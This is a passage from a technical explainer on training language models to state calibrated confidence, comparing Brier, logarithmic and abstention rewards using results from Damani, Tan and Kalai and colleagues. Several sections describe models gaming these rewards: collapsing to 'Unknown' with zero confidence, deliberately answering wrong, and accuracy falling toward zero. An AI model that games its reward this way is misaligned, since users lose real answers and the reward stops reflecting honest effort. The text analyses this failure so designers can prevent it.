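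Calibration transferred only partly to the other datasets, where stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. That is half the error of the untrained model, but too much for a user who needs answers given with 90% confidence to be right 90% of the time.

### How large the weight can be

With an honest confidence, the best expected reward for an answer is

p − λp(1 − p)

The reward's slope with respect to p is 1 − λ + 2λp. Its minimum is 1 − λ, at p = 0, so the reward rises with p over the whole range only if λ is at most 1. If λ is larger, a worse answer can receive a higher reward. Damani and colleagues put their λ on the correctness term instead, so they require it to be at least 1.

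A logarithmic penalty has the same defect. If the penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, with a weight of 1, the best expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The table compares the rewards for an honest model:

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier, λ = 1 | Brier, λ = 2 | Logarithmic, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.063 | −0.125 | −0.312 |
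| 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | −0.193 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 2, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores 0, while an honest attempt with a 25% chance of being right scores −0.125 on average. An honest attempt scores above 0 only if its chance of being right, p, is above 50%. With the logarithmic penalty, p has to exceed about 65%. Lowering the weight λ on that penalty narrows the range of p where an honest attempt scores below 0, but no positive weight removes it, because the slope of the expected score is 1 + λ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when p is small enough.

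In the image problem, the ideal classifier was the same for every α because changing a label could not make an outlier easier to detect. With language models, the second term depends on whether the answer is right, so a model can always make the outcome predictable by deliberately answering wrong. The designer has to ensure that doing this doesn't improve the objective. But α now has an upper limit that follows from the objective and can be found without knowing the share of outliers.

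Even λ = 1 weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. The best expected reward is then p², where p is the chance of a correct answer, so raising p from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075, compared with 0.05 under the correctness reward.

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic penalty on a toy task in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. The model soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. With the Brier penalty, accuracy on the same task was 34.4%. The logarithmic penalty did little harm on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%.

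*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure on real questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, with different rewards and sorted the test questions by difficulty. The figures are accuracies in percent, and the first three columns use HotpotQA with paragraphs removed.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
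|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Brier, λ = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Logarithmic, weight 1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Logarithmic, weight 0.19 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 53.3 | 31.4 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 33.1 | 31.7 |

At λ = 2, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts for a model that stops attempting questions it is unlikely to answer correctly. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic penalty with a weight of 0.19 (1/ln 202) was harmless, because it favours not attempting an answer only when the chance of being correct is below 1 in 203.

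The theory describes incentives, but training does not always follow them. On BigMath, λ = 2 did no visible damage, even on questions that the model usually got wrong. The Brier-log hybrid, a reward that Tan and colleagues prove safe, still lost 20 points on the easy DeepMath questions. A designer should keep λ at or below 1 and still check accuracy.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A model that can decline to answer needs only a rule for when to do so. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong. Guessing can't lower a score under such grading, and it may raise it, so a developer who wants a high score should train the model to guess. This grading is equivalent to setting α to zero in the combined objective.

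Their remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p exceeds t, so t is a cutoff on confidence, as in Chow's rule. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. The paper misprints the second as 2, which would correspond to a cutoff of two thirds. A designer can also choose the penalty first and derive the cutoff from it. If a false answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

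They also want the test to state t in the question. This addresses a difficulty from the theory of outliers, where a single predictor usually could not be good at every weight. When the weight is part of the input, one model can answer boldly at t = 0.1 and cautiously at t = 0.9. The option to abstain will stay useful however good models become, because some real questions are inherently unanswerable, as OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out.

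The Brier reward is a version of this test with a hidden cutoff. Suppose the examiner draws t at random with density 2(1 − t), so low cutoffs are more common, and counts the model as answering whenever its stated confidence q is above t. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² on average and a wrong one loses q², which are exactly the Brier rewards at λ = 1. Tan and colleagues prove that, apart from constant offsets, every reward they call safe is a mixture of such tests.

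Training a model to obey a stated cutoff has proved difficult, even though the arithmetic is simple. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drew a new t between 0 and 1 for each training question and put the scoring rule in the prompt, but the trained model's rates of refusal and false answers hardly changed with t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a training method meant to fix this. *TIAR* (2026) drops the stated cutoff and adapts abstention to the difficulty of the question, which is simpler for the user but no longer lets them choose t.

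A fixed reward for abstaining teaches a model less about calibration than a confidence penalty does. Damani and colleagues trained one model with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. When they made it answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for the combined reward. The best response under the abstention reward depends only on whether p is above one half, so training doesn't encourage the model to distinguish 60% from 95%. If a designer can apply a cutoff t outside the model, training for calibrated confidence looks like the better choice, because t can be changed without retraining.

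### Where the correct answers come from

HaloScope and CCS train their detectors without correct answers, though HaloScope probably used some to choose its settings. The calibration rewards and the penalties for wrong answers all require knowing whether each training answer is right. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence that the model states during its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach to several possible answers, but both of these newer variants still compare the model's output with a known answer.

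In calibration training, the correctness reward already requires a verdict on every answer, and the penalty reuses that verdict. So for questions with checkable answers, the second term needs no additional labels, and the designer can measure both risks on a fresh sample of questions.

The reward depends on how accurately the checker marks answers. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues required an exact match with the reference text, which can reject a right answer that is worded differently. If a checker wrongly rejected a tenth of right answers at random, a model that was always right would get the highest average reward by stating a confidence of 90%. For mathematics, they found that checker errors could destabilise training, so they kept only problems with numerical answers.

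Many requests have no answer that a program can check. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, but someone still has to look for falsehoods. A model trained on mathematics and trivia will also state its confidence in the biographies it writes, and nobody can tell whether that confidence is calibrated unless someone checks them.
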